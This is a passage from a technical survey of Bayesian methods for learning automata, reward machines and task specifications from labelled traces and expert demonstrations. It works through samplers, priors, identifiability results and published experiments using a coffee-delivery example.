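This formula is of little use if the sample contains only accepted traces, because a one-state automaton that accepts everything makes no errors. In that case the learner can use a probabilistic automaton, in which each state *q* has a probability π(*q*, *x*) of producing the symbol *x* next. The probability of a trace is the product of these values along its path:

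$$P(x_1\dots x_T\mid A)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(q_t,x_t),\qquad q_{t+1}=\delta(q_t,x_t).$$

An automaton that allows more traces has to spread its probability over all of them, so over-general candidates get a lower likelihood even when the data include no rejected traces.

### One proposal, step by step

The standard algorithm is Metropolis–Hastings. From the current automaton *A*, it draws a proposal *A′* with probability *q*(*A′* | *A*) and moves there with probability

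$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(S\mid A')\,P(A')\,q(A\mid A')}{P(S\mid A)\,P(A)\,q(A'\mid A)}\right).$$

Otherwise it stays at *A* and counts *A* again. The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, so the algorithm doesn't need a list of all the candidates.

For an automaton with three states and two symbols, a simple proposal picks one of 15 single changes with equal probability. Each change either redirects one of the six transitions to one of the two other states, or switches one of the three states between accepting and rejecting. Every change is as likely as its reverse, so the *q* terms cancel too.

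Suppose the chain is at the coffee automaton and the proposal redirects the *o* transition in state 0 from state 0 to state 1. This gives the second-stop automaton, which also fits all of Sample A. The chain always accepts this move under a uniform prior, but under the loop-favouring prior it accepts with probability (1/5)/(3/5) = 1/3 and always accepts the reverse move. It therefore spends three times as long at the coffee automaton as at the second-stop automaton, which matches the ratio of their prior probabilities.

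If the proposal instead redirects the *c* transition from state 0 back to state 0, the new automaton rejects *co* and makes one error. With η = 0.1 and a uniform prior, the chain accepts this move with probability 0.1/0.9, or one ninth.

### Testing a sampler on Sample A

We know the posterior for Sample A exactly, so we can use it to test a sampler. With three states, no noise and a uniform prior, the sampler should give a probability of 1/2 that the task accepts *oo*, 1/3 that it accepts *cc* and 4/9 that it accepts *cco*.

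The 108 named solutions form two groups of 54, one for each naming of states 1 and 2. In one group, *c* leads from 0 to 1 and only state 2 accepts, while in the other, *c* leads from 0 to 2 and only state 1 accepts. Moving between the groups takes at least three changes, and every automaton on the way contradicts a label. Without noise, a chain that makes single changes therefore never leaves the group it starts in. This doesn't matter here, because each group contains each of the 54 languages once.

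Other gaps separate automata that accept different languages. Suppose the observer adds two labels to Sample A, *cco* accepted and *cccoo* rejected. Thirteen three-state DFAs now fit, apart from renaming. In twelve of them, a second coffee changes nothing and an office visit leads out of the accepting state. In the thirteenth, coffee moves the task from state 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, while an office visit moves it from 1 to 2 and otherwise changes nothing. Any one change to this automaton contradicts at least one label, so a noise-free chain that starts there stays there and gives it probability 1. A chain that starts among the other twelve never reaches it and gives it probability 0. The correct value under a uniform prior is 1/13.

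### Noise, tempering and larger moves

With label noise, every automaton has positive probability, so the chain can cross such gaps. To leave the cycle automaton, it can redirect *c* in state 1 back to 1, which makes *cccoo* an error, and then redirect *o* in state 2 to remove the error. How often it does so depends on η. The table uses Sample A and a uniform prior over the 5,832 ways to fill in a three-state table with a fixed start state.

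| η | Chance of accepting a move that adds one error | Share of time at automata that fit Sample A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 1/99 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 1/999 | 98% |

If the labels are known to be correct, a learner can still run the chain with noise and keep only the visits to consistent automata. The relative frequencies of these automata match the noise-free posterior. This requires a longer run, since at η = 0.1 the learner discards 71% of the visits even for this tiny sample.

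Parallel tempering runs several chains at different noise levels and occasionally proposes to exchange their automata. For a chain with noise level η, let *r* = η/(1 − η). If chain 1 has the lower noise level and the chains' automata make *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> errors, the exchange is accepted with probability min(1, (*r*<sub>1</sub>/*r*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*e*<sub>2</sub>−*e*<sub>1</sub></sup>). The high-noise chain explores more freely, and the low-noise chain always accepts a proposed exchange for an automaton that fits at least as well as its own. Gradually lowering the noise in one chain gives simulated annealing, which searches for a single best candidate. Topper and colleagues apply it to reward machines.

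Larger proposals also help. Swapping the names of two states connects the two groups for Sample A, and changing two transitions at once connects the cycle automaton to the other twelve. But a ten-state automaton over two symbols has 190 possible single changes and 17,235 possible double changes, and most double changes make the fit worse.

Another remedy is to sample only the transitions. For fixed transitions, the learner can sum the likelihood over all choices of accepting states, one state at a time. Single changes then connect the two groups for Sample A even without noise, although the cycle automaton remains isolated. *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm* similarly evolves only the transition table and uses a deterministic procedure to choose the best state labels.

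### A uniform prior over tables is not uniform over languages

The 5,832 tables describe only 1,054 languages, and some languages have far more tables than others. A language that needs all three states has two tables, one for each naming. The empty language has 1,188, because any table in which all the reachable states reject describes it. A uniform prior over tables therefore gives the empty language 594 times the probability of the coffee automaton's language.

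Without noise the imbalance disappears for Sample A, because every consistent language needs three states. With η = 0.1 it largely determines the result. The posterior probability that no trace can complete the task is 36% under a prior uniform over tables, but 0.12% under a prior uniform over languages. Even a sampler that works perfectly will give 36% if its programmer draws every table entry at random.

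*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) generates test problems more carefully. It draws transitions uniformly, makes each state accepting with probability 50%, and discards any DFA that has unreachable states or whose states all accept or all reject. In the example here, these filters leave 2,592 tables and eliminate the empty language. But languages that need only two states still have about 22 tables each on average, while those that need three have two each.

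To give languages of the same size equal weight, the learner can discard every visited table that is not a minimal DFA. Each remaining language then has exactly (*n* − 1)! tables, where *n* is the number of states. If the chain also moves between sizes, the prior for each table has to include a factor of 1/(*n* − 1)!, or larger automata gain weight merely because their states can be numbered in more ways.

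Some nondeterministic automata have interchangeable states, so swapping those states' names leaves the transition table unchanged. These automata have fewer distinct tables, so sampling tables uniformly produces them too rarely. Héam and Joly (2015), in *On the Uniform Random Generation of Non Deterministic Automata Up to Isomorphism*, used Metropolis–Hastings to sample automata with dozens of states uniformly, treating automata that differ only in state names as the same.

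### Sampling automata with no fixed number of states

The best-developed samplers learn from unlabelled sequences. *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata*, by Pfau, Bartlett and Wood, samples probabilistic automata with deterministic transitions and no upper limit on the number of states. Its prior favours reusing states. Each symbol has its own distribution over destination states, and a shared template makes some destinations more likely for all symbols. The last symbol is therefore highly informative about the current state. A prior for tasks would probably need a different design, since in most tasks the state an event leads to depends mainly on the state the task is already in.

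Because transitions are deterministic, the data and the transition table determine the whole path of states. Pfau and colleagues can therefore average over the symbol probabilities exactly, using only the number of times *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> that state *i* produces symbol *j*. With two symbols and a uniform prior on each state's probabilities, a state that produces *a* coffees and *b* office visits contributes the factor *a*! *b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!.

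An automaton can generate the sequence *cocococo* by alternating between state 0, which produces the coffees (*c*), and state 1, which produces the office visits (*o*). Each state contributes 4!/5! = 1/5, so the likelihood is 1/25. If the proposal redirects the *c* transition from state 0 back to state 0, the automaton is still in state 0 when the next *o* arrives. No data have used the *o* transition from state 0 so far, so the sampler draws its destination from the prior at that moment. If the destination is state 0, all eight symbols come from one state and the likelihood falls to 4! 4!/9! = 1/630.

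The sampler also draws its proposals from the prior, so the prior cancels and the acceptance probability is the ratio of the likelihoods, here about 4%. Changing one transition moved every office visit to a different state and removed state 1. On long sequences, such changes make the sampler unlikely to accept large jumps.

Pfau and colleagues trained the sampler on 9,986 characters of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and measured perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next characters, so lower is better. Averaging over samples gave 5.13, compared with 5.46 for the single best automaton and 7.89 for a hidden Markov model, in which transitions are random. A smoothed model that predicts each character from the previous three also reached 5.13, but it needed 2,023 states, while the sampled automata averaged 366. Models with longer contexts did better,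 reaching 4.69 at best. Averaging did not help on 150,000 bases of mouse DNA, where it and the single best automaton both scored 3.72.

They also generated data from three known automata with up to seven states. The average number of states in the samples approached the correct number as the amount of data grew. *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues, 2012) considers agents that have imperfect sensors and must learn about their domain while performing a task in it.

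### Collapsed Gibbs sampling in the PAutomaC competition

Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time from its exact distribution given all the others, so it never rejects a move. It is called "collapsed" if the learner has first averaged over the probabilities, as in the example above. In *Marginalizing Out Transition Probabilities for Several Subclasses of PFAs*, Shibata and Yoshinaka (2012) applied collapsed Gibbs sampling to nondeterministic probabilistic automata. On data from the preliminary stage of PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata, the method did better than state merging and a model based on variable-length contexts, but it needed a lot of computation. Their team later won the competition with it.

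In a nondeterministic automaton, several paths can produce the same symbols, so the sampler redraws the hidden state at each position in the data. Each redraw changes only a few counts, and the computation for a full pass grows as the number of states times the length of the data. The deterministic sampler cannot make such local changes, because one new transition can alter the rest of the path. But an agent that plans with a nondeterministic automaton has to track a probability distribution over its states.

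The team typically ran ten chains of 20,000 passes, discarded the first half of each and averaged 1,000 samples. Across 50 competition problems, the average perplexity was 0.13% above the best possible value, compared with about 1.9% for greedy state merging. A chain took from about seven minutes to eleven hours. The team also needed up to 150 further runs per problem to choose the number of states and one parameter of the prior.

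### Exact posteriors over small machines

If the class is small enough, the learner can compute the whole posterior and need not rely on a sampler. In *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013) did this for 36,660 machines with one to five states that produce sequences of 0s and 1s. These machines are topological ε-machines, which are probabilistic automata with deterministic transitions that remain minimal even if all the transitions out of a state are equally likely. For each machine, they traced the data from each possible start state, averaged over the symbol probabilities, and then averaged over the start states.

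Their prior is proportional to *e*<sup>−β*n*</sup> for a machine with *n* states. The size of β matters because there are so many more large machines than small ones. The prior probability of each size follows from their counts:

| States | Machines | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003% | 5.4% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.02% | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 78 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1,388 | 3.8% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
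| 5 | 35,186 | 96.0% | 63.4% | 0.3% |

Strelioff and Crutchfield chose β = 4, under which each extra state divides a machine's prior probability by about 55. They preferred estimates of a process's memory that approach the true value from below, and with β = 2 their estimates started too high and fell as data arrived.

One test process never produces two 0s in a row. After 32 symbols, the most probable machine had one state, with a posterior probability of 73%. Using only this machine would give an estimate of zero memory with no uncertainty. The full posterior gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.56 bits for the memory, which contains the true value of 0.92 bits. The correct machine had a posterior probability of 79% after 64 symbols and 99.7% after 128.

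The version space shrank much less. After 131,072 symbols, 6,225 of the 36,660 machines could still have produced the sequence, mostly because a larger machine can contain the correct one and leave its other states unused. The posterior concentrates on one machine because the others assign some of their probability to sequences that never occur. A learner with only positive data therefore learns far more by weighting candidates than by eliminating them.

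Another test used a process that no finite machine in the class can describe. After 16,384 symbols, the most probable machine had only 8.6% of the posterior, and four others were about as probable. The estimate of the process's randomness was still accurate. A posterior that remains spread over several machines after so much data can indicate that the true process lies outside the class, but a high posterior probability for one machine would not prove that the process lies inside it.

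Computing one such posterior took 0.6 to 1.6 hours in unoptimised, single-threaded Python. The complete list of machines with up to eight states has about two billion entries, and processing them all at the same rate would take roughly four to ten years.

Exact calculation scales further for context trees, which predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) develops exact recursive algorithms for them. But context trees cannot replace task automata. The coffee automaton has to record a delivery however many events follow it, and a fixed number of recent symbols cannot do that. Sampling also brings little benefit for some context trees. In preliminary tests for *Approximate learning of parsimonious Bayesian context trees* (2024), Gibbs sampling rarely improved on a greedy clustering algorithm.

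### Labelled traces

Metropolis–Hastings can also be used on labelled traces, as the Sample A example shows, but work on noisy labels has mostly searched for one good automaton. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco replace the discrete transition table with a probabilistic one, adjust it by gradient descent and obtain a single DFA. They report that this copes better with noise and larger problems than combinatorial methods. The evolutionary algorithm mentioned earlier also accepts noisy labels and returns one automaton. Researchers have meanwhile applied sampling to richer models of unlabelled data, such as the grammars in *Learning (k,l)-Context-Sensitive Probabilistic Grammars with Nonparametric Bayesian Approach*.

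For a small task, a sampler is easy to write and quick to run. Each proposal requires running the new automaton on the traces, unless it redirects a transition that no trace uses. With 860 traces of 20 events each, a million proposals take at most about 17 billion steps, or about three minutes on one processor core at 100 million steps per second. Pfau and colleagues had a larger task. Their sampler proposed a change to every transition in use on each pass, so rereading the whole text for each proposal would have taken more than 50 billion steps over the 15,000 passes that they discarded at the start.

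### How long to run the chain

The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs, from any starting point, for its distribution to get close to the posterior. For automata it is usually unknown, and no sampler can keep it short for every sample unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomized algorithms, which is widely believed to be false. If η is small enough, nearly all of the posterior probability lies on consistent automata whenever any exist. A sampler that always mixed quickly would then find one quickly, which would solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one exists.

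Users therefore rely on indirect checks. They plot the likelihood and the number of states over time, discard the early part of the run, and compare chains with different starting points. In Pfau and colleagues' plot for *Alice*, both quantities level off. But a chain that cannot leave one region also produces a level plot. On one PAutomaC problem, ten chains with different starting points gave clearly different scores, and most had not settled after 10,000 passes.

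The comparison has to use quantities that do not depend on state names. Two noise-free chains for Sample A in different groups would give opposite answers on whether state 2 accepts, though both could have the right posterior over languages. It is better to compare the probability that the task accepts *oo*.

Agreement between chains is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the example with thirteen consistent automata, suppose a learner starts ten noise-free chains, each at one of the thirteen chosen at random. The probability that none starts at the cycle automaton is (12/13)<sup>10</sup>, or 45%. In that case, however long the chains run, all ten agree on every quantity and give the cycle automaton probability 0, even though it fits every label.

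## Posteriors over reward machines from an expert's demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a task from an expert's demonstrations, without labels or rewards. The posterior gives a candidate reward machine more weight if it explains the expert's choices, and the learner has to plan with the machine to check this.

### From choices to a likelihood

If the learner assumed a perfect expert, one mistake would rule out the true machine. Topper and colleagues therefore assume a noisily rational expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to *e*<sup>α*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the action's value under the candidate machine and α sets how close to optimal the expert is. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α, so a demonstration can't determine both α and the scale of the rewards.

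The probability of a whole demonstration *D* is the product of the probabilities of the expert's choices and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under every candidate, so these probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule.

To take history into account, the learner runs the trace λ<sub>*i*</sub> that preceded each action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> through the candidate machine to find its state *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, then looks up the *Q*-values of the pair ⟨*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *u*<sub>*i*</sub>⟩ in the product of the environment and that machine. The posterior is

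$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s_i,u_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_{a}e^{\alpha Q(s_i,u_i,a,R)}}.$$

Each candidate has its own product and its own *Q*-values. Two candidates can also place the expert in different machine states at the same moment.

### An expert in a corridor

For example, a corridor might have five cells, with the office at the left end and the coffee machine at the right end. The expert starts in the cell next to the office and can step left or right. Completing the task earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. The best plan under the coffee automaton is to walk right to the coffee machine and then back to the office, which takes seven steps. Under the second-stop automaton, it is to enter the office, step out and enter again, which takes three.

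Suppose the expert walks right to the coffee machine. With α = 10, the two automata give these steps the following probabilities.

| Step to the right | Coffee automaton | Second-stop automaton | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 73% | 18% | 4.1 |
| second | 75% | 20% | 3.8 |
| third, reaching the coffee machine | 78% | 50% | 1.6 |

Together, the three steps multiply the odds of the coffee automaton against the second-stop automaton by about 24. If the two started out equally probable and were the only candidates, the coffee automaton would now have a probability of 96%. The walk back to the office doesn't change the odds, because both automata are in state 1 once the expert has coffee, and from there they describe the same task.

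The strength of this evidence depends heavily on α. The first step alone favours the coffee automaton by a factor of 1.1 if α = 1 and by about 2,200 if α = 50. The data do not include α, so a learner that sets it too high will be far too confident after a few steps.

### Searching for the most probable machine

Topper and colleagues fix the number of states *n*, the alphabet and a finite set of possible rewards. A candidate then consists of two tables, which give the next state and the reward for each state and symbol. With three states and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 46,656 pairs of tables for two symbols and about 2.2 billion for four.

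The prior covers both tables. Besides the probability of 3/5 for a transition that leads back to its own state, each transition has a probability of 3/4 of paying nothing. If *m* is the number of symbols, *G* the number of possible rewards, *i* the number of zero-reward transitions and *j* the number of loops, the prior is proportional to

$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1/4}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i}\left(\tfrac35\right)^{j}\left(\frac{2/5}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j}.$$

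Topper and colleagues exclude the machine whose reward is always zero, because it would have the highest probability under this prior. It would also make every action equally good, so the expert's behaviour would be pure noise.

The search uses simulated annealing. An earlier version changed one table entry per proposal and got stuck, because escaping a poor candidate often requires several changes at once. The final version changes each entry to a random value with probability *p*, and always changes at least one entry. The probability *p* starts at 0.5 and falls until a proposal changes only one or two entries on average.

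The rule for accepting a proposal also differs from the standard one. Ordinary annealing raises the whole posterior ratio to the power 1/*T*, where the temperature *T* falls during the run. Topper and colleagues use α = 50, and over thousands of decisions this produces likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior has no influence. They therefore apply the temperature only to the likelihood and accept a move from *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>2</sub> with probability

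$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D\mid R_2)}{P(D\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right).$$

The temperature never falls to 1. In the coffee experiment it starts at 100,000 and stops at 300, and the final choice of machine also uses 300. At that temperature, 10,000 observed decisions count for about as much as 33 would at a temperature of 1. To make up for having one loop fewer, a three-state machine needs a likelihood more than 10<sup>143</sup> times as high, though this requires it to give each of the 10,000 decisions only about 3% higher probability on average. The result is still the MAP estimate of a heavily flattened posterior, and the user has to tune the settings that determine how flat it is.

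### Results in three gridworlds

In the first gridworld, the expert must reach a recharging station while avoiding lava and water, and can dry off on a towel after getting wet. The second is the coffee delivery task with decorations that the expert must not step on. In the third, delivering weak coffee earns a reward of 1 and delivering strong coffee earns 2. For each task, Topper and colleagues ran the search three times and kept the machine with the highest score. They then trained an agent on that machine and measured its true reward over 100 episodes.

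| | Recharge | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the machine | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert episodes, and steps in each | 1,000 of 25 | 100 of 100 | 300 of 100 |
| Proposals per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average reward of the expert | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Average reward of the agent | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The agent can beat the expert because the expert is noisy by design, while the agent fully optimises the machine it has inferred.

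These scores are weak evidence of whether a machine is correct. Only the coffee machine was exactly correct. The recharge machine also rewards an agent that recharges while wet, because the expert rarely did this and the demonstration contained almost no evidence against it. In the two-coffee machine, an agent that steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee ends up holding weak coffee, when the task should be over. Neither error lowered the score, because the best route in each gridworld avoids the situation it affects. If someone flooded the direct route to the recharging station, an agent with the recharge machine would have no reason to dry off.

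The algorithm returns a single machine without a probability. A posterior could have revealed both errors, because machines with and without them would have had similar weights. The algorithm also needs the correct number of states in advance. Topper and colleagues suggest that reversible-jump MCMC, which can move between candidates of different sizes, might be able to infer that number.

### One planning problem per proposal

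A sampler for labelled traces only has to run each proposed automaton on the data. With demonstrations, changing one table entry can alter the value of every action in every state, so Topper and colleagues solve the product again for each proposal. They use policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's value and improving the policy. The two-coffee task required solving the product 30,000 times over three runs. If each solve took a tenth of a second, a million proposals would take 28 hours, while a label sampler can process that many in about three minutes.

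The likelihood uses *Q*-values only for situations that occur in the demonstration. Topper and colleagues therefore suggest planning methods that concentrate on those situations, but had not worked out how to apply them. Planning also requires the environment's transition probabilities. If the learner estimates these from data, its errors will carry over to the posterior.

### Known structure, unknown rewards

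Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, reverse this division of work. A person designs the machine's states and transitions but leaves the reward values blank, and the learner fills in these "holes" from demonstrations. In one task, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. The machine for it has eight holes, for events such as opening a door or closing it again.

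Their learner does not solve a planning problem for each candidate. It trains three things in turn:

- an agent, which learns from the machine with the currently most likely hole values
- a neural network that assigns rewards so as to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's
- a normal distribution over the hole values, which the learner adjusts so that the machine's rewards match the network's, with a penalty if the mean of the distribution violates constraints set by the designer.

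One such constraint is that the rewards for two particular events must sum to at most zero. Constraints like this can stop an agent from earning reward by endlessly doing and undoing the same step.

Zhou and Li tested this on three tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds, with ten demonstrations each. A single demonstration was enough for an average return of at least 0.8 on two tasks and 0.7 on the third. The inferred rewards also worked on larger versions of the same tasks. Without the designer's constraints, however, the method failed on the two harder tasks. Constraining only the signs of the rewards was enough to restore performance, and on one task the agent learned faster this way than with the full set of constraints.

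The normal distribution is an approximate posterior over reward values, but Zhou and Li use only its mean to train the agent and do not test whether its spread is accurate. The distribution treats the holes as independent and has a single peak, so it cannot represent two rewards that are each uncertain but have a well-determined sum, or two quite different settings that explain the expert's demonstrations equally well. It also gives no probability to any structure other than the designer's.

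### Averaging machines and averaging rewards

As Topper and colleagues recall, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that when rewards have no memory, an agent minimises its expected loss by optimising the mean of the posterior over rewards. This works because the return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its return under the mean reward equals the mean of its returns under all the candidates.

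Topper and colleagues chose a MAP estimate partly because they did not see what it would mean to average reward machines. In state 0, the symbol *o* leads to state 0 in the coffee automaton and to state 1 in the second-stop automaton, and there is no state halfway between. State names are also arbitrary, so averaging a machine with a renamed copy of itself would be meaningless. Zhou and Li can meaningfully average reward values because all their candidates have the same structure.

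The learner can still average the outputs of different machines, since every machine assigns a reward to each step of each trace. With the posterior probabilities of 96% and 4% from the corridor as weights, the mean reward is 0.04 for the second office visit in *oo* and 1 for the office visit in *co*. Ramachandran and Amir's argument applies unchanged to these means.

The averaged reward is also a reward machine, whose states record the state of every candidate. For the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton, six of the nine pairs of states are reachable. With many candidates, the combined machine becomes as hard to plan with as an ensemble.

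Averaging the candidates' optimal *Q*-values takes less computation, since the learner already has them, but the averages are too high. Each optimal *Q*-value is calculated as if the agent will follow the best plan for that candidate, but the agent has to follow one plan without knowing which candidate is true.

### What more demonstrations cannot settle

Some candidates remain tied however long the learner watches. Potential shaping assigns each machine state *u* an arbitrary number Φ(*u*) and adds γΦ(*u′*) − Φ(*u*) to the reward of every step from *u* to *u′*, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the corridor). This lowers the *Q*-values of all actions in state *u* by the same amount, Φ(*u*), so the probabilities of the expert's choices don't change.

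Suppose Φ is 0.5 for state 1 of the coffee automaton and 0 for the other two states. The new machine gives a reward of 0.45 for fetching coffee, −0.05 for each step in which the robot carries it without delivering it, and 0.5 for the delivery. An expert behaves identically under both machines, but a person reading them might conclude that fetching coffee is an achievement in itself in only one of the two tasks.

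Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that even a completely known policy determines the reward only up to an arbitrary function of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a second freedom, moving reward between the possible next states without changing its expected amount. In an environment with 108 states and four actions, a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state has 46,656 entries. By the paper's formula, which combines the two freedoms, the rewards that give every policy the same return as a chosen reward form a space of at least 46,331 dimensions.

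Reward machines leave much less ambiguity because they have far fewer rewards to choose. A three-state machine that reads two events and a symbol for empty steps has nine rewards, and shaping leaves three of them undetermined. Topper and colleagues remove most of the remaining ambiguity by fixing the set of possible rewards in advance. Allowing only 0 and 1 rules out the shaped coffee machine, which the demonstration alone cannot do.

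*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes exactly which rewards are consistent with an expert who never errs. Under a fixed policy, *Q*-values are linear in the rewards, and the expert's chosen action must have a *Q*-value at least as high as any other action's. Each comparison gives a linear inequality, so the consistent rewards form a convex polytope, which always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. For reward machines, each transition structure has its own polytope, and the full solution set is a finite collection of these polytopes.

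Observing a different situation can break ties of this kind, but observing the same expert for longer can't. Cao and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, observing two agents with different discount rates is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matrix rank test for whether observing two experts with the same reward in different environments is enough to do this.

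### Listing every structure that fits a policy

A machine's transition structure is easier to determine than its rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the fact that if the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different traces, the traces must lead to different machine states. In the corridor, an expert in the cell next to the office tends to go right if it hasn't fetched coffee yet and left if it has, so ε and *c* cannot lead to the same state.

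Each such pair of traces becomes a constraint in a SAT formula, like the clauses that keep conflicting tree states apart. The solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints, and it can list every solution by adding blocking clauses. This step requires neither rewards nor the environment's transition probabilities. A second step finds reward values that make the expert's policy optimal.

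Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if an optimal expert would behave identically under both in the given environment. They prove that the learner only needs the expert's policy for traces of up to |*S*|*u*² steps, where |*S*| is the number of environment states and *u* is an upper bound on the number of machine states. In the proof, they run the true machine and a learned one side by side. The environment and the two machines have at most |*S*|*u*² joint states, so a longer trace must visit one of them twice. Removing the loop between the two visits gives a shorter trace that ends in the same joint state, so any conflict between long traces also appears between short ones.

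In practice, much shorter traces can be enough. For a task with 16 cells and four machine states, in which the agent patrols four rooms in order, the bound is 256 steps, but six steps were sufficient. The solver returned six solutions, and each was the true machine with its states renamed.

A block-stacking task was more ambiguous. The true machine has four states, including a success state that gives a reward of 1 forever and a failure state that gives 0 forever. Nothing the expert does in either state changes the reward, so the expert acts at random in both. With a limit of three states, the solver still found a machine that fits the policy. With a limit of four and the same traces of up to eight steps, it found more than 1,000 solutions. An expert's behaviour may therefore not show whether a task has succeeded or failed, which matters to anyone who wants to use the machine for a new agent.

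Shehab and colleagues also usually assume that immediately repeating a symbol has no further effect. This assumption reduced the number of constraints for the patrol task from 168,341 to 7,264, but it also excludes candidates before any data arrive. The second-stop automaton violates it, because a second *o* takes that automaton from state 1 to state 2.

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner has to judge whether two sets of action frequencies differ by more than chance. Shehab and colleagues treat them as different only if a confidence bound supports it. If an expert in a given state goes right 75% of the time after one trace and left 75% of the time after another, the learner must see the expert in that state about 82 times after each trace, assuming four actions and a threshold of 0.001. If the split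 is 55% to 45%, it needs about 2,050 observations after each.

Some pairs will still be wrong. In an experiment with a million trajectories of a simulated robot arm, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the constraints were false, and no machine satisfied them all. The learner then used weighted MAX-SAT, which satisfies as many constraints as possible, and found two different machines, each with two ways of naming its states. On 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze, the same approach gave a single two-state machine, in which the mice first look for water and then explore or return home.

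There are many more candidates if the learner does not know which environment states produce which events. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer this labelling together with the machine in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. For a task of picking up and dropping off goods, more than 150,000 combinations of labelling and machine fitted the expert's policy on traces of up to three steps. With traces of up to nine steps, 12 remained, all equivalent up to renaming. For the patrol task, traces of up to nine steps gave 414 million constraints, which took up about 25 GB of memory. The solver used only a sample of them, but the computation still took two hours.

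With long enough traces, the SAT approach finds every transition structure in the solution set up to the chosen size. It returns only one set of reward values for each structure, although shaping allows infinitely many. It assigns no probabilities, but a learner could add them by applying a prior and the noisily rational likelihood to each structure. Policy-equivalent machines have the same likelihood, so their relative weights depend only on the prior, however many demonstrations the expert gives in that environment.

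## Posteriors over pass-or-fail task specifications from demonstrations

Many tasks, such as delivering coffee, either succeed or fail, so a DFA or temporal formula that accepts or rejects whole traces is enough to describe them, without rewards of different sizes. In this section, "specification" means such a DFA or formula. The learner assumes that most of an expert's demonstrations satisfy an unknown specification.

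Specifications can carry over to new environments more reliably than learned rewards. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) learned a reward for a gridworld in which an agent must recharge without touching lava. When they removed one charging tile, an agent following the same reward entered the lava. The rule "never touch lava" has the same meaning in both worlds, and a designer can combine it with other rules using "and".

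Demonstrations can also reveal rules that people leave out when they write a specification. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) used example demonstrations that followed 12 rules. When participants wrote the rules formally, nine of the 12 each appeared in at most a fifth of their answers. Every rule appeared more often in the participants' own demonstrations, though a demonstration can satisfy a rule by accident.

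### The specification that accepts everything

A one-state automaton that accepts every trace fits any set of successful demonstrations. It is also the smallest automaton, so a prior that favours small automata makes it more probable. The likelihood therefore has to favour restrictive specifications. If most behaviour would fail a specification and the expert keeps passing it, the expert is probably trying to satisfy it.

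Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measure this by comparing the expert with an agent that acts at random. Let *p* be the probability that the expert satisfies the specification φ, and *r* the probability that uniformly random actions do. Many distributions over traces have success rate *p*. They choose the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond that rate. It multiplies the random probability of every successful trace by one constant and that of every failed trace by another:

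$$P(\xi\mid\varphi)=P_{\text{random}}(\xi)\times\begin{cases}p/r & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ (1-p)/(1-r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the specification that accepts everything, *p* and *r* are both 1, so the demonstrations are no more likely than under random behaviour.

In the corridor from the previous section, suppose that each episode lasts seven steps and that stepping into a wall has no effect. Random actions then produce 128 equally likely sequences, of which one satisfies the coffee automaton and 51 satisfy the second-stop automaton. Suppose the expert fetches and delivers coffee once, and *p* = 1 for every candidate. Compared with the specification that accepts everything, the coffee automaton makes this demonstration 128 times as likely, and the second-stop automaton makes it 2.5 times as likely. The demonstration therefore shifts the odds toward the coffee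 automaton over the second-stop automaton by a factor of 51, compared with 24 under the noisily rational likelihood with α = 10.

The learner does not know *p*, so it uses the share of the demonstrations *X* that satisfy φ. If all specifications are equally probable beforehand, this gives

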